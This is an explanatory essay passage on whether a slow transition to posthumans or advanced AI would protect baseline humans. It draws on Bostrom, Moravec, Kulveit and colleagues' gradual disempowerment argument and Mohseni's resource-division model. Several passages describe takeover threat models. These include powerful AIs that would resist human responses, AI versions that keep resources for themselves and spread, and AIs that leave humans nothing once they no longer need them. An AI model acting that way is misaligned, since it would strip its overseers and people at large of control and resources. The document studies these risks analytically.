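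Bostrom argued in the FAQ that modern societies use law to stop citizens from attacking each other, even though some are much stronger or cleverer than others. He expected enhancement to produce a continuum of people that overlapped with the unenhanced, rather than two separate species. He pointed out that the tallest 90% of the population don't band together to enslave the shortest 10%, though they already could.

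A gradual transition could protect baseline humans by creating a continuum of enhancement, much like the continuum of height. Tall people have little reason to enslave the shortest tenth of the population, since many have short parents or children, and anyone who helped would have to worry about who would be next. Enhanced people would be in a similar position while the continuum lasted. The protection would fail if one group pulled so far ahead that its members never expected to be on the weaker side.

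Reason adds that liberal institutions have increasingly restrained technologically superior groups from wiping out others, which was the norm for most of history. That record is encouraging, but weaker groups often won protection partly because stronger ones needed their labour, taxes or votes, and posthumans might need none of these.

Bostrom separately considered a single being, or a small group, that could take over the planet. In that case he relied on its creators for safety rather than on the law. They would have to give it humane inclinations and, before running it, make a strong case that running it was safer than the alternatives. His reassurance about humans and posthumans living together therefore applies mainly to a gradual transition.

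A slow transition could make a pre-emptive attack more likely. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) draws on a standard idea from the study of war, that a side growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still can. People could watch the balance of power move against them every year during a 20-year take-off, whereas hardly anyone would have time to start such a war during one that lasted 100 hours.

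### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also just by being necessary to them. If AI gradually took over human work and thinking, both kinds of influence would weaken.

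Their example of how an economy serves people is the sale of coffee. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mostly because employers need their work. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national output. If companies replaced their workers with AI, less money would go to people, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Companies that insisted on close human oversight might lose to competitors that didn't.

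States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which relies on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens. Human soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, while machines might obey. Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that kills too many of its followers tends to die out with them. Such an ideology might survive if AIs could keep spreading it.

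Attempts to protect one of these systems might weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. The payments replace lost wages, but they leave people dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than today, but their share of the economy shrinks and most economic activity no longer has anything to do with them. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people are permanently disempowered only if they also lose every realistic way to regain their influence. A slow transition could preserve some of those ways for longer, but people might not notice when they lost the last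 one.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats the slow pace of a gradual transition as a reason for hope. By the time an AI takeover is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AIs would resist any response. A gradual loss of influence would give people time to understand the problem and use AI to help solve it, unless the AI had badly misdirected goals. Handing decisions to an AI that shared human goals might even give people more control over events.

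Whether a gradual transition is safer for baseline humans depends on how much competitive advantage a group loses by keeping people in charge. Defenders of the disempowerment argument imagine two groups of humans and AIs that compete for a week, after which only the more powerful group survives. One group tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other gives the same instruction but requires that humans stay in charge. The first group probably wins, though its humans may no longer control it.

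Critics reply that company directors and politicians want to keep their own power, and could ask AI advisers which arrangements would make them lose it. The thought experiment also assumes that any disadvantage is fatal. A country could probably survive if human oversight reduced its output by 1%, but it might not if oversight made every military decision take a week instead of a second.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article, puts more trust in politics because people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. It adds that taxing AI earnings may do less economic harm than taxing people, since AIs may not respond by working less. Kulveit and colleagues, however, argue that democratic procedures could continue while mattering less and less. There is a precedent in Britain, where the tax office still collects customs duties in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government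 spends them. But English kings didn't lose their power without conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflicts of this kind. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that limits it, such as protest movements or a change in how people see AI. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI, perhaps before it exists. One of his models is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

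If Jedlička is right, a gradual change in technology could still feel abrupt to the people living through it. Their resistance might preserve human influence, although Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Resistance might also start the kind of violent conflict that a slow transition was supposed to prevent.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and evidence. The comparison with oil states is among the most concrete parts of the argument, but it has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still is one. Institutions built early enough may therefore survive after a state stops depending on its citizens, which is a point in favour of a slow transition.

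### Competition among posthumans

Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes how competition could remove what people value even if posthumans descended from people. In one scenario, uploads replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the same work more efficiently, until society is highly productive but contains no conscious beings. In another, posthumans stay conscious but give up humour, love, art and games, because those who only work outcompete those who spend resources on such things.

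Even a small difference in growth rates could let posthumans who only work far outgrow those who also spend on pleasure. Suppose two groups start out equally rich. The first only works, and its wealth grows by 10% a year. The second spends a little on pleasure, and its wealth grows by 9%. After 250 years the first group is about ten times as rich, without having attacked or cheated anyone. Bostrom later called a world that had lost all consciousness in this way a "Disneyland with no children", a phrase that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

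His remedy was a "singleton", a single highest authority that would coordinate the whole world, such as a democratic world government or a superintelligent machine. Having many parties makes it less likely that one badly designed mind will control everything, but it also keeps the competition going. A hard take-off that produced one dominant mind could end the competition at once, but people would then depend entirely on that mind's goals.

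A gradual transition also gives selection more time to act on AI systems. According to Mohseni, if versions that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, AI systems' concern for humans will last only while someone reliably penalises those versions. For example, developers might withdraw them or customers might stop using them.

Moravec proposed moving the competition away from Earth. In his book *Robot* (1999), fully automated companies do the work, and people live like pensioners on the taxes the companies pay. Built-in laws keep the machines tame on Earth, but machines compete freely in space. People who want to become more than human must give up their place on Earth and join them there.

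Leaving Earth to unenhanced people would let them live at their own pace however quickly things changed elsewhere, but they would have dangerous neighbours. Moravec himself wrote in 1992 that a superhuman mind that failed to keep up with those around it would probably be eaten. Earth's neighbours would give up very little by leaving it alone, but all of them would have to do so. If 1,000 independent powers each had a 0.1% chance of trying to seize Earth in a given century, the chance that at least one would try would be about 63%. The others might stop it if they had a reason to.

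### The limits of extra time

A slower transition gives people more warning and more chances to correct mistakes, and it probably involves more parties. But it doesn't reduce the final difference in power between posthumans and unenhanced people, and posthumans would still need a lasting reason to make room for them.

Mohseni shows why with a model in which humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Before AI, humans had all of it. AI then makes resources s times as productive in human hands, so humans are as well off as before if they get a share of 1/s. Without human help, the AI can produce only a fraction θ of what it could produce with it. An AI that cares nothing for people will therefore give them a share x only if

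1 − x > θ

If s is 10, humans need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before. Assuming that this is also enough to keep their labour and infrastructure going, the AI has a selfish reason to leave them that much only while it could do less than 90% as well alone (θ < 90%). If the AI needed no human help, humans could keep a tenth only by threatening to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce.

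This condition doesn't include the speed of the transition. A slow transition might keep θ below 90% for decades instead of months, which would give people more time to influence what the machines wanted. But companies would also have more time to build robots that could replace human workers, which would raise θ.

In Mohseni's model, once machines no longer need people, humans whose resistance wouldn't deter the AI stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. If the AI always wants more resources, and each unit becomes worth more to it as its abilities grow, even strong concern eventually stops being enough, because the level required approaches complete agreement with human interests.

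Very unequal partners can stay together for a long time, but usually on the stronger one's terms. Mohseni's examples include mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. They descend from free-living bacteria and have survived inside other cells for more than a billion years, but most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, which now controls them. Domestic animals similarly depend on people, who largely decide which of them breed.

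Enhanced humans might also stop caring about baseline humans over many rounds of self-modification and competition, and a slow transition might involve as many rounds as a fast one.
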